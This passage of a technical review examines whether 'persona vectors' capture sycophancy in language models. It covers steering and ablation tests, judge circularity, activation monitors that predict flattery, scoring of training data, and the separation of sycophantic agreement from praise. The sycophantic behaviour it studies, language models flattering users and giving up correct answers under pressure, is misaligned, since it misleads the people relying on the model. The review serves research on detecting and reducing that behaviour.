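Persona vectors are less vulnerable to this problem. Izawa and colleagues added vectors at 0.5 to 10 times the natural difference for most sites, and up to 14 times for heads. The low end of this range is close in size to the change a system prompt produces. But even a vector of that size can still affect behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

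Shih and colleagues also give an example of better evidence. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the models' internal record of the current state. If the models use this record, they should apply the next move to the edited state. They did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equivalent edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the models' answers changed accordingly.

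A similar test is possible for sycophancy. If the direction represents a disposition to please, adding the same vector should make the model support a tax cut when the user favours it and oppose it when the user doesn't. If the vector simply makes the model more positive about everything, its answers won't follow the user's opinion.

Subtracting the vector gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses this direction to produce sycophancy. Subtraction removes most of the sycophancy that a positive system prompt causes. In Anthropic's fine-tuning experiments, it also reversed sycophancy that came from training and appeared without a prompt asking for it. Both results are expected if the model uses this direction, but a strong enough push towards candour could also cancel out sycophancy that the model produces in some other way. Subtraction also reduced general ability in Anthropic's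 models, so some of the change may be a side effect of wider damage.

Removing attention heads is more informative than steering against the direction. Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen positive system prompts and set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. The trait scores dropped sharply. Removing random heads had no such effect, and neither did removing high-scoring heads from two layers where steering had done little. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, so the model wasn't just breaking down. A similar experiment on Llama gave similar results.

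This is good evidence that the model relies on these heads to express a trait that the system prompt asks for. It is only partial evidence about the direction, because setting a head to zero removes its whole output, of which the sycophancy direction is only one part. The sharp drop also came from removing heads in up to three layers, so it can't all be attributed to the three heads in layer 20.

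The experiment also used prompted sycophancy. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, so these heads may be passing along the instruction to flatter without contributing to flattery that arises from training. Removing the heads in layers 20 and 15 didn't lower IFEval scores, which counts against the idea that they relay instructions in general, but they could still relay instructions about manner.

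A more direct experiment would start with a model that flatters users without being told to. Researchers would then remove only the part of each activation that lies along the sycophancy direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

Projecting $v$ out of the activations sets their component along $v$ to zero, whereas subtracting a fixed multiple of $v$ can push that component past zero, towards candour. If projecting $v$ out removed the flattery but left warmth and fluency intact, the case that the model uses this direction would be much stronger.

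### Does the judge only find what the prompts asked for?

The system prompts and the judge's guide come from the same written description, and they overlap closely in the versions that Izawa and colleagues print. The description, one of the positive prompts and the judge's guide all mention telling users what they want to hear and putting agreement ahead of accuracy. A critic could say the test is circular, because the vector comes from text that matches the description and the judge then looks for text that matches it.

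The best reply is that matching words in the prompts and the guide don't guarantee a high score. The malice vector was produced by the same process, with the same kind of overlap, but steering towards malice under negative prompts scored between 0.8 and 6.1 in the conservative comparison of sites. The judge is also given only the question and the answer, with no indication of whether the model was steered.

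People also broadly agree with the judge. Izawa and colleagues showed three people pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair had more of the trait. For sycophancy, each person agreed with the judge on 9 of 10 pairs. But in every pair, the judge had rated both answers as coherent and given one a trait score above 80 and the other a score between 10 and 30. The result shows that the judge can recognise obvious sycophancy, but not whether a rise from 40 to 55 is meaningful. The agreement among three companies' judges in *PERSONA* doesn't address the circularity, because all three used the same evaluation protocol.

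Because of this overlap, the test shows only that the vector produces the mixture of praise and agreement in the description. To find out whether it also produces sycophancy by an independent definition, researchers need a test that they didn't derive from the description. *Don't Lose Focus* uses two existing sets of questions with fixed answers. One is a 2025 version of TruthfulQA, with 791 questions that each have a correct answer and a tempting false one. The other contains about 24,500 questions on 16 kinds of behaviour. Because the answers are fixed, these questions can't reveal flattery, but they can show whether a model gives up a true answer for a more welcome one.

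### Would any large vector do the same?

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, the Qwen model's function vector produced 54% of the reference effect, while three other meaningful vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, produced between 61% and 67%. A random vector produced 18%. In the Llama model, the effect was much more specific to the function vector, which produced 82% of the reference effect, while none of the comparison vectors produced more than 9%.

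Different vectors can also lead to the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet they changed how independently the model acted in much the same way. So even if adding the sycophancy vector makes a model sycophantic, it may be only one of many directions that have this effect.

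There is fairly strong evidence that the effect of the sycophancy vector is not just generic disruption of the model. The vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues made from shuffled labels had almost no effect on the traits, and Kelkar and colleagues ran controls with random vectors. In addition, adding the sycophancy vector raises the trait score and subtracting it lowers the score, whereas generic disruption should have similar effects in both cases.

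None of these controls can show that the vector is specific to sycophancy, because a vector for a related trait could pass them all. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, test for specificity by comparing a vector with one built the same way for a rival target and scoring every answer for both targets.

The researchers chose Kantian deontology, in which an act's rightness depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results. Telling a model to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. Steering with a vector for either theory moved both scores in the same direction, and the choice of vector made almost no difference. At the larger of two strengths, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical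 answers between a twentieth and a third of the time, although on one of the three models most of these were the same as the model's answers without steering.

The geometry explains why. Two vectors $v_K$ and $v_U$ always have a shared part and a part that separates them:

$$s = \frac{v_K + v_U}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{v_K - v_U}{2}$$

If both vectors have length one and their cosine similarity is $c$, the part that separates them accounts for a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. In these models, that fraction was only 5–8%. The rest mostly corresponded to a general request to apply some ethical theory, so the vector's main effect was broader than the specific request it was named after.

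The sycophancy vector may be more specific than Xu and Sun's vectors for ethical theories. Xu and Sun built each vector by comparing an instruction to apply a theory with a neutral instruction, so the vectors kept everything the two theories have in common. The sycophancy pipeline compares opposed instructions, to please and to be candid, which should remove more of what they share. Vectors of the same kind as Xu and Sun's also did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, and sycophancy is arguably closer to a tone than to an ethical theory. However, only the positive prompts assign the model an unusual role, and they also invite enthusiasm, so the sycophancy vector may include both.

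The sycophancy vector may instead represent warmth, which is the natural alternative explanation. To test this, researchers could build a second vector from prompts that ask for warm, encouraging and honest answers, then steer with each vector and score the results for both traits. If the warmth vector produced as much sycophancy as the sycophancy vector, the original validation would be much weaker evidence that the sycophancy vector is specific to sycophancy.

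### Sycophancy or a caricature of it?

Flattery in ordinary life is often subtle. Steering at high strength can produce something closer to parody, and a judge that scores responses on praise and agreement may give it a high sycophancy score.

Two steered texts from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who also steer with vectors from early in pretraining, show how this can happen. In one, a base model continues a story in which Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. Without steering, Alex says he guesses it's a good thing, which is mildly sycophantic. With steering, Alex "would be told that it was", his clients love him and the office is buzzing with excitement, but he never praises the process. The judge gave the steered text a trait score of 79.2 and a coherence score of 63.

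The other text scored 77.1, and Alex again receives the praise rather than giving it. Both texts have a flattering tone but reverse the roles. These examples show that a high trait score and passable coherence aren't enough to establish that anyone in the text is being sycophantic. We can't conclude from them that most high scores are mistaken, because stories from a base model are a harder case than answers from a finished assistant.

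Researchers usually guard against incoherent parody by counting only coherent answers. Izawa and colleagues use a coherence threshold of 80, which would exclude both stories. Steering still raises sycophancy in the answers that remain, so such parody can't account for the whole effect. But the amplification scores are modest, at 9.6 on Qwen and 19.1 on Llama for the usual steering site. Demonstrations at high strength exaggerate what the vector can do while the model still writes well.

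A steered answer can be coherent and still exaggerate sycophancy beyond what a real flatterer would say, for example by calling a question about bus timetables brilliant. Researchers could test for this by mixing steered answers with unsteered ones that have matching trait scores and asking people to tell them apart. Suppression, which also has better scores, is less open to this objection because its goal is an ordinary, candid answer.

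## Can the direction predict sycophantic answers and the training data that causes them?

In a prediction test, researchers measure the projection of the model's activations onto the sycophancy direction and check whether high values come before sycophantic behaviour. Unlike a steering test, this doesn't change the activations. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Steering with it might make the model flatter users even if the projection doesn't predict when the model will flatter them without steering, or the projection might reliably predict flattery that the direction doesn't cause.

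Anthropic reports that projections taken before an answer predict how the model will behave in that answer, and that projections of training data predict how a model will behave after training on it.

### Reading the direction before the answer

To test whether the direction predicts sycophantic answers, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and paired them with different user questions. They projected the model's activations from before the answer began onto the trait's persona vector, then compared the projection with how strongly the answer showed the trait. For sycophancy, malice and hallucination, the projection was higher when the answer showed the trait.

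This result wasn't guaranteed, because the vector is computed from the tokens of finished answers, while the measurement is taken before the model starts answering. After reading only the prompt, the model's activations already contain something that distinguishes sycophantic answers from candid ones. In principle, a monitor could use this to warn users before they see any flattery.

But these cases are easy to predict without looking inside the model. If a system prompt tells the model to agree with everything, anyone who reads it will expect sycophancy. A monitor is more useful when sycophancy is harder to predict from the text.

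The correlation may also come mostly from differences between the prompts. Let $x$ be the projection, $y$ the trait score and $p$ the system prompt. The covariance of $x$ and $y$, which measures how far they rise and fall together, splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid p],\, \mathbb{E}[y \mid p]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x,y \mid p)\big]$$

The first part compares the averages for different system prompts. The second compares answers given under the same system prompt.

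Suppose five system prompts have average projections of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and average trait scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Under each prompt, the projections have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 10, but the two are unrelated. The overall covariance is then 40, all of it from differences between the prompts' averages, and the overall standard deviations are 1.5 and 30. The overall correlation is $40/(1.5 \times 30) \approx 0.89$, even though the projection can't help predict which answers under any one prompt will be sycophantic.

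In an ordinary conversation the system prompt doesn't change, so a monitor has to detect differences between answers given under the same prompt. A strong correlation across graded system prompts doesn't show how well it can do this, if at all.

### Five levels of sycophancy

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a tool that uses this kind of reading to help people design their own chatbots. The user writes a system prompt, and a chart shows which traits the chatbot is likely to have. The researchers used contrasting system prompts to extract vectors for eight traits from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tool scores a user's prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto each vector.

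To check the scores, they had Anthropic's Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five levels of intensity. They then fitted a straight line to the requested levels and the projections. For sycophancy, $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, was 0.56 or 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. $R^2$ was about the same for the encouraging trait, between 0.73 and 0.90 for five others, including empathy and toxicity, and only 0.34 for hallucination.

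The sycophancy score therefore contains information about the prompt, but much of its variation comes from something else. Prompt length may account for some of it. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores even when the meaning was the same, so a user could raise the sycophancy score by deleting a redundant sentence.

The regression also uses the level that Haiku was asked for, not the sycophancy of the chatbot's answers. If a prompt meant for level 4 produces mild answers, a high score counts as a success when it should count as an error. The researchers chose the layer using the same 25 prompts per trait, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

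They then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and guess its traits. The guesses differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse, counting opposites such as "sycophantic" and "honest" separately. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the scores. Showing people the chart increased their trust in the chatbot, which is a little worrying because the sycophancy reading is so rough.

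### Monitoring a conversation

A reading taken from the system prompt can become outdated as a conversation continues, so a monitor would need to take a new one at every turn. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models depart noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the system prompt has less influence as other text accumulates.

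*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also uses turn-by-turn projections, but onto the main axis along which a model's activations vary when it plays different roles. It treats movement along this axis as drift away from the usual assistant. Across three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, drift was most common in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. Turn-by-turn projections can therefore pick up differences in long conversations, but a model may drift from its usual role without becoming sycophantic.

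A sycophancy monitor may have to detect small changes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should have corrected or challenged them. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points. The paper studied only the models' answers, but we can estimate the effect on a projection. If 7 in 100 answers change from candid to sycophantic, the average projection moves by about 7% of the distance between the two kinds of answer. That distance was 3.61 in the earlier three-dimensional extraction example, so the shift would be about 0.25. A developer might notice this shift when averaging over thousands of conversations, but ordinary variation would probably hide it in a single conversation.

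There is some evidence that directions of this kind work on new data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built a sycophancy direction from a model's answers in five flattering roles, such as yes-man and cheerleader, and five critical ones, such as skeptic and blunt adviser. Projections onto this direction helped identify sycophantic answers, without further training, in five datasets that they hadn't used to build it. They describe the transfer only as "non-trivial".

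They also trained classifiers on the raw activations. The five datasets fell into two groups, and classifiers did well within the group they were trained on but poorly on the other. Reducing the activations to their positions along the three main axes of variation between roles improved transfer between the groups. Contrasting roles therefore seem to make a classifier less dependent on peculiarities of its training data.

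However, these projections average over the answer's tokens, so they detect sycophancy only after the model has written the answer. The test sets are also small, with 22 to 40 examples each, and half of the examples are sycophantic. If a monitor caught 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 20% of candid ones, 80% of the answers it flagged on such a set would be sycophantic. If only 5% of all answers were sycophantic, that share would fall to about 17%.

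There doesn't seem to be a published test of the sycophancy vector itself on natural conversations with many turns. The transcripts used in *DelusionEval* (2026) would suit one. They come from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots, and the paper uses a language model to judge which harmful behaviours are present. Running the vector on the same conversations would show whether it detects those behaviours earlier than a judge that reads only the text.

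### Scoring training data before training

The second kind of prediction uses a quantity called projection difference. Anthropic describes it as an estimate of how much a training sample would increase a trait. The announcement doesn't set out the calculation, but a natural way to make such an estimate has four steps:

1. Take a training sample, which consists of a user's request and the answer that the model will learn to give.
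2. Run both through the model, average the activations over the answer's tokens and project the average onto the persona vector.
3. Have the model write its own answer to the same request, and project that in the same way.
4. Subtract the second projection from the first.

If $r$ is the request, $y$ the training answer and $y'$ the model's own answer, the result is

$$\Delta(r, y) = \frac{\big(\bar h(r, y) - \bar h(r, y')\big) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

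where $\bar h$ is the average activation over an answer.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer matters because training changes a model only where the sample differs from what the model already does. Suppose a training answer to a request for a birthday poem projects to 4.0 and the model's own answer projects to 3.5, a difference of 0.5. Another training answer, to a question about a business plan, projects to only 2.5, but the model's own answer projects to 0.8, a difference of 1.7. Training on the second sample should increase sycophancy more, even though that sample is less sycophantic.

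Anthropic says projections were good at predicting which of its purpose-made training datasets would induce which traits, but those datasets, like the graded system prompts, were designed to differ. A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. The researchers trained separate models on samples with high projection differences, samples with low ones, and random samples. Models trained on the high group became more sycophantic than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low group typically became less so. The same was true of malice and hallucination.

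This is better evidence than the experiment with system prompts, because nobody wrote the conversations to produce sycophancy and the random group provides a baseline for training on ordinary samples. The pattern also held after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait, so the vector detected something that the language model had missed.

However, the test compares groups from the extremes of a very large dataset. It doesn't show how well projection difference ranks the samples in between, whether any particular high-scoring sample is harmful, or what the high-scoring samples have in common.

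### Why does romantic roleplay activate the direction?

Some samples that activated the sycophancy vector were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay. This is surprising if sycophancy means giving up the truth to please someone, because these requests have no correct answer.

This is less surprising given how broadly researchers define sycophancy for their judges. The definition in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) covers excessive agreement, praise and validation, and a character who adores the user and goes along with every suggestion does all three. On this reading, the vector works as defined, but the definition covers more than most people mean by sycophancy.

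The vector may also be responding to emotional intensity or role-playing, either of which the contrasting system prompts could have introduced. If it responds to role-playing, a scene with a cold or hostile character should also score highly, and if it responds to warmth, so should a love letter that the user wants to send to somebody else.

Another kind of sycophancy vector appears to be linked to cheerful, personal text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive activation addition to extract sycophancy directions from three open models, then projected the models' training data onto them. Datasets involving personas tended to score highly. The highest-scoring datasets tended to be subjective, describe named people and use words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring were drier and more factual. The directions come from paired answers that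 are single letters, which can't differ in cheerfulness, so the models themselves may represent agreeing with someone and writing cheerfully in overlapping ways.

Romantic language and sycophancy also occur together in practice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that every participant's chatbot had claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity for them, and describes chatbots as highly sycophantic. The participants weren't a representative sample, and two behaviours can appear in the same conversation without sharing a direction. Still, the flagged roleplay may not be a false alarm. To test whether those samples teach flattery in general, one could train a model on them alone and then ask it to assess business plans.

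### When every example looks harmless

Yang and colleagues investigated which stage of training makes models sycophantic. Many researchers blame preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the chosen one. The other candidate is supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues measured each sample's projection relative to the average for all the training data they scored, so a value of zero means the sample is average.

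| Model | Average projection, supervised fine-tuning | Average projection, preference training | Fine-tuning examples per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

Because the averages are similar and the fine-tuning data is much larger, they conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy from fine-tuning. They note that the projections don't prove causation. Unlike Anthropic, they didn't train new models on high-scoring and low-scoring samples.

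Counting exposure in this way can mislead, because preference training depends on the contrast between a chosen and a rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after preference training. After ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. The chosen answers have the same projection in both cases, so their projection alone can't predict the difference.

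Yang and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair. In all three models, the chosen answers had higher average projections onto the direction, which predicts more sycophancy after preference training. This prediction was more accurate for questions of opinion, the kind used to extract the direction, where agreement with the user rose in OLMo and Tülu and stayed the same in SmolLM3. When users disputed a correct answer about maths or medicine, SmolLM3 and Tülu became less likely to give in, and OLMo became only 3.3 points more likely.

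The 3.3-point increase is hard to reconcile with the 20-point increase that Blank and colleagues found for the same model at the same stage, but the tests differ considerably. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, and OLMo already gave in 60.5% of the time before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues also tried to find the preference pairs responsible for sycophancy. They subtracted the model's average activation before preference training from its average activation afterwards, instead of using a persona vector, and looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in a similar direction. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs found this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. For sycophancy, dropping as many as 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had no useful effect.

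The training signal for sycophancy seems to be spread across the whole dataset. In nearly half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Only 11 examples contain a user correcting a fact, and none shows sycophantic agreement. Yet when Blank and colleagues trained on the large-and-small pairs with the labels swapped, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%. The student model apparently learned to be more like the model that wrote the chosen answers and less like the other, including in how sycophantic it was.

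This failure shows that removing the worst samples, the obvious use for projection difference, won't always prevent sycophancy. The projections may still be accurate, because no method of ranking pairs would help much if almost every pair carries a little of the signal. For such data, an average over the whole dataset may be more informative than the score of any one sample.

Developers can also train a model first and use its behaviour in one domain to predict its sycophancy in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on sycophantic legal or medical advice, then compared how often they were sycophantic in that domain and in others, such as finance and sport. After a standard transformation of the rates, the relationship was nearly linear. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth model's rates in new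 domains with a median $R^2$ of 0.94. This method needs no access to activations, but it works only after training, and the training examples in the study were openly sycophantic.

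## What kind of sycophancy does the direction capture?

Persona vector researchers use "sycophancy" for several kinds of behaviour. Anthropic describes it as insincere flattery, Izawa and colleagues as excessive agreeableness, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness.

Flattery, agreement with a user's mistakes, and a generally agreeable manner can occur separately. Suppose a user shares an essay that names Nice as the capital of France and asks for the model's opinion. The model could flatter the user by calling them a gifted writer, but then point out that the capital is Paris. It could agree with the mistake by confirming in a flat tone that the facts are right, without any praise. Or it could say the essay has some interesting ideas and not mention the capital, which is agreeable but neither flatters the user nor endorses the mistake.

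*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have also measured sycophancy as taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's political views, and failing to question how the user frames a problem. A vector extracted from a mixture of these behaviours could represent any of them. To find out which behaviours share a direction, researchers have to extract a direction for each and compare them.

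### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) examines three behaviours. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct answer.

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a false claim, so $y = c$ but $c \neq y^*$.
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a true claim, so $y = c = y^*$.
- Sycophantic praise: the model praises the user extravagantly, whether or not the claim is true.

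If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

A model may repeat a false claim because it cannot answer the question correctly. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the user expressed no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

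They used nine datasets, which cover simple arithmetic, which country a city is in, the meanings of Spanish words, negated versions of the city and Spanish datasets, which of two numbers is larger, which is smaller, common factual claims, and counterfactual claims. For each item, they varied independently whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be clearly excessive. They also included lukewarm remarks such as "perfectly adequate", so that the praise direction wouldn't respond to every comment about the user.

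They computed a difference of averages for each behaviour, as for a persona vector, but used only the activation at the end of the reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, the cosine similarity between the directions from arithmetic and from common factual claims was 0.68 at the final token but −0.12 two tokens earlier, so averaging over a whole response may blur distinctions that are clear at its end.

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the behaviours by combining each one's nine directions into a single main direction per layer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity then fell to about 0.07, nearly a right angle, by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with both agreement directions stayed below 0.2 throughout. The researchers found the same pattern in four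 other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models from the 2025 persona vector work.

They then steered with each direction. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
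| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Steering mostly affected only the targeted behaviour. On Qwen3-30B, it remained selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from the steering direction, so the selectivity doesn't depend on overlap between them.

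Steering had less effect on harder questions. On a set of 2,451 prompts in which users suggest answers to questions that people often get wrong, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time. Strong steering raised this to 52.7% or lowered it to 45.3%, while genuine agreement moved by at most 0.2 points. In conversations where the user keeps pressing a false assumption, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, and praise didn't change.

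The evidence on praise is also more artificial. The model had to complete the phrase "you are", and a classifier rated the adjective it chose. This shows whether steering makes the model describe the user more flatteringly, but not whether the model would volunteer a compliment in an ordinary answer.

### Is sycophantic agreement a separate mechanism?

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that praise and two kinds of agreement have distinct, independently steerable representations. Praise does seem to be distinct from agreement, but a simpler account also fits the results for the two kinds of agreement.

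Suppose the model has one direction $A$ for agreeing with the user and another, $T$, for the answer being true, and that activations are just sums of the two. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, then relative to the overall average, sycophantic agreement is at $A - T$ and genuine agreement is at $A + T$. If $A$ and $T$ are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the two agreement directions is

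$$\cos(A - T,\; A + T) = \frac{\lVert A \rVert^2 - \lVert T \rVert^2}{\lVert A \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, where the model presumably hasn't yet computed whether the answer is true, $T$ is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. When $T$ is as long as $A$, the cosine is 0. The measured cosine of 0.07 would mean that $T$ is about 93% as long as $A$.

This account also predicts that steering is selective. Adding $A - T$ pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes make it more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement barely changes. The model would then have only a general tendency to agree and a record of what is true, with no separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

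The difference matters because a vector that contains mostly $A$ would suppress both kinds of agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a vector of this sort on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. He subtracted the average activation when the model agreed with a user from the average when it disagreed, without separating true claims from false ones. He then tested both sides of each topic. For example, one user told the model that cats are better than dogs, and another told it the opposite.

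A model that agrees with two users who make opposite claims is probably being sycophantic. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so it may have a stable view.

On topics where Llama agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism, by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. An ordinary sycophancy test would have missed this second drop because it measures only agreement with false claims, and Llama almost never agreed that the Earth is flat even before steering.

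Buchan found that the model's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement, but the steering vector projected equally onto both. He steered at layer 8, where the effect was largest. If Llama resembles the models Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, the two kinds may not have fully separated by that layer. A vector built to contrast them at a later layer might distinguish them better.

The persona vector for sycophancy probably has some of the same problem. Several of its negative prompts mention disagreement, so subtracting the vector may make the model more contrary as well as more honest. Stable MMLU scores wouldn't rule this out, because MMLU questions don't include a user's opinion. Buchan's two-sided questions would be a better test.

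### What a mixed vector does

Four of the five positive extraction prompts ask for agreement, and two of those also ask for praise or flattery. Based on this count, agreement should dominate the vector, but the balance between agreement and flattery also depends on how much each instruction changes the model's answers. For example, a single request for flattery could change the wording of every sentence in an answer.

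A small example shows why the mix matters. Let $u_A$ and $u_P$ be directions of length one for sycophantic agreement and praise, at right angles to each other, and suppose that the extracted vector is

$$v = 3u_A + 4u_P.$$

The vector $v$ has length 5, so its cosine similarity is 0.6 with agreement and 0.8 with praise. An answer with 4 units of agreement and no praise has a projection of $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$ onto $v$. An answer with 3 units of praise and no agreement has a projection of $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. Both answers have the same projection, although the first endorses a falsehood and the second gives a compliment.

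Steering has a related problem. Suppose training has made a model give in to users, adding 3 units of agreement, without making it flatter them. Subtracting $v$ removes the added agreement but also lowers praise to −4, so the model stops giving in and becomes cold or even insulting. Using a smaller coefficient to keep the model polite would leave some of the sycophantic agreement in place.

A falling trait score can also mislead. If the judge counts both compliments and agreement with false claims, the score may drop sharply when only the compliments have disappeared. A user who asks about a drug dose could still have a wrong number confirmed, in a more neutral tone.

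Steering with one sycophancy vector can work even if the behaviours are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with Nora Belrose's (2023) mathematical result that a difference of averages overlaps with the linear representations of the behaviours that went into it, even when the labels lump several of them together. Adding the vector therefore moves all of them somewhat. A successful steering test can't show that sycophancy is a single trait, because we would expect the same result from a mixture.

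### Sycophancy as a combination of personality traits

Sycophancy can also be described in terms of more basic traits. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. It proposes, for example, that willingness to compromise plus liveliness minus fairness might produce flattery for social advantage.

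They wrote 200 contrasting pairs for each dimension and another 200 for sycophancy, extracted vectors with contrastive activation addition, and measured the cosine similarities between the vectors. They used small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no correlation with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality.

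The direction also correlated notably with honesty-humility, which the researchers attribute to modesty. This is surprising because HEXACO describes people with low honesty-humility as flattering others to get what they want. The correlation may have arisen because the contrasting texts for both traits shared a style. The researchers say they need more varied texts to reduce this kind of entanglement.

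The link with extraversion may have a similar cause, since HEXACO's extraversion includes enthusiasm and energy, and sycophantic text is often enthusiastic. The cosines also don't measure how much each trait contributes. If the extraversion and agreeableness vectors overlap, the sycophancy vector could be close to one of them only because it is close to the other. Fitting the sycophancy vector as a combination of all six trait vectors would help separate their contributions.

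Jain and colleagues call these results preliminary. They hadn't yet tested whether adding the proposed combinations makes a model sycophantic, so the study shows that the vectors are similar but doesn't establish a causal link.

Behavioural evidence links sycophancy to agreeableness instead. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models personas that varied in agreeableness, and more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of them. However, models were often less sycophantic with a persona than without one. These results don't necessarily conflict with the cosines, since an agreeable character can be sycophantic by giving in quietly, without the effusiveness of an extraverted one.

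*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, looked at motives for sycophancy. It used system prompts to make a Gemma-2 model sycophantic out of warmth, a desire for approval or fear of conflict, and gave the model 948 situations with social pressure. A judge identified the condition from the answers only 57.8% of the time, but a linear classifier applied to the activations separated the conditions perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

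Each motive had its own system prompt, so the classifier may have separated the motives perfectly by detecting the prompt. The researchers also tried situations that created the pressure without a persona. A classifier still separated the motives with 96.7% accuracy, but it may have detected the kind of situation. The researchers' best evidence is that classifiers trained on one set-up separated the motives in the other with up to 81.7% accuracy, after they corrected for the average difference between the set-ups.

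They also found that all three motives shared a dominant sycophancy direction and differed only in smaller components. Removing the motive-specific components changed the model's predictions by less than 7%. So a single direction may capture most of what matters for motives, unlike for agreement and praise.

### Saving the user's face

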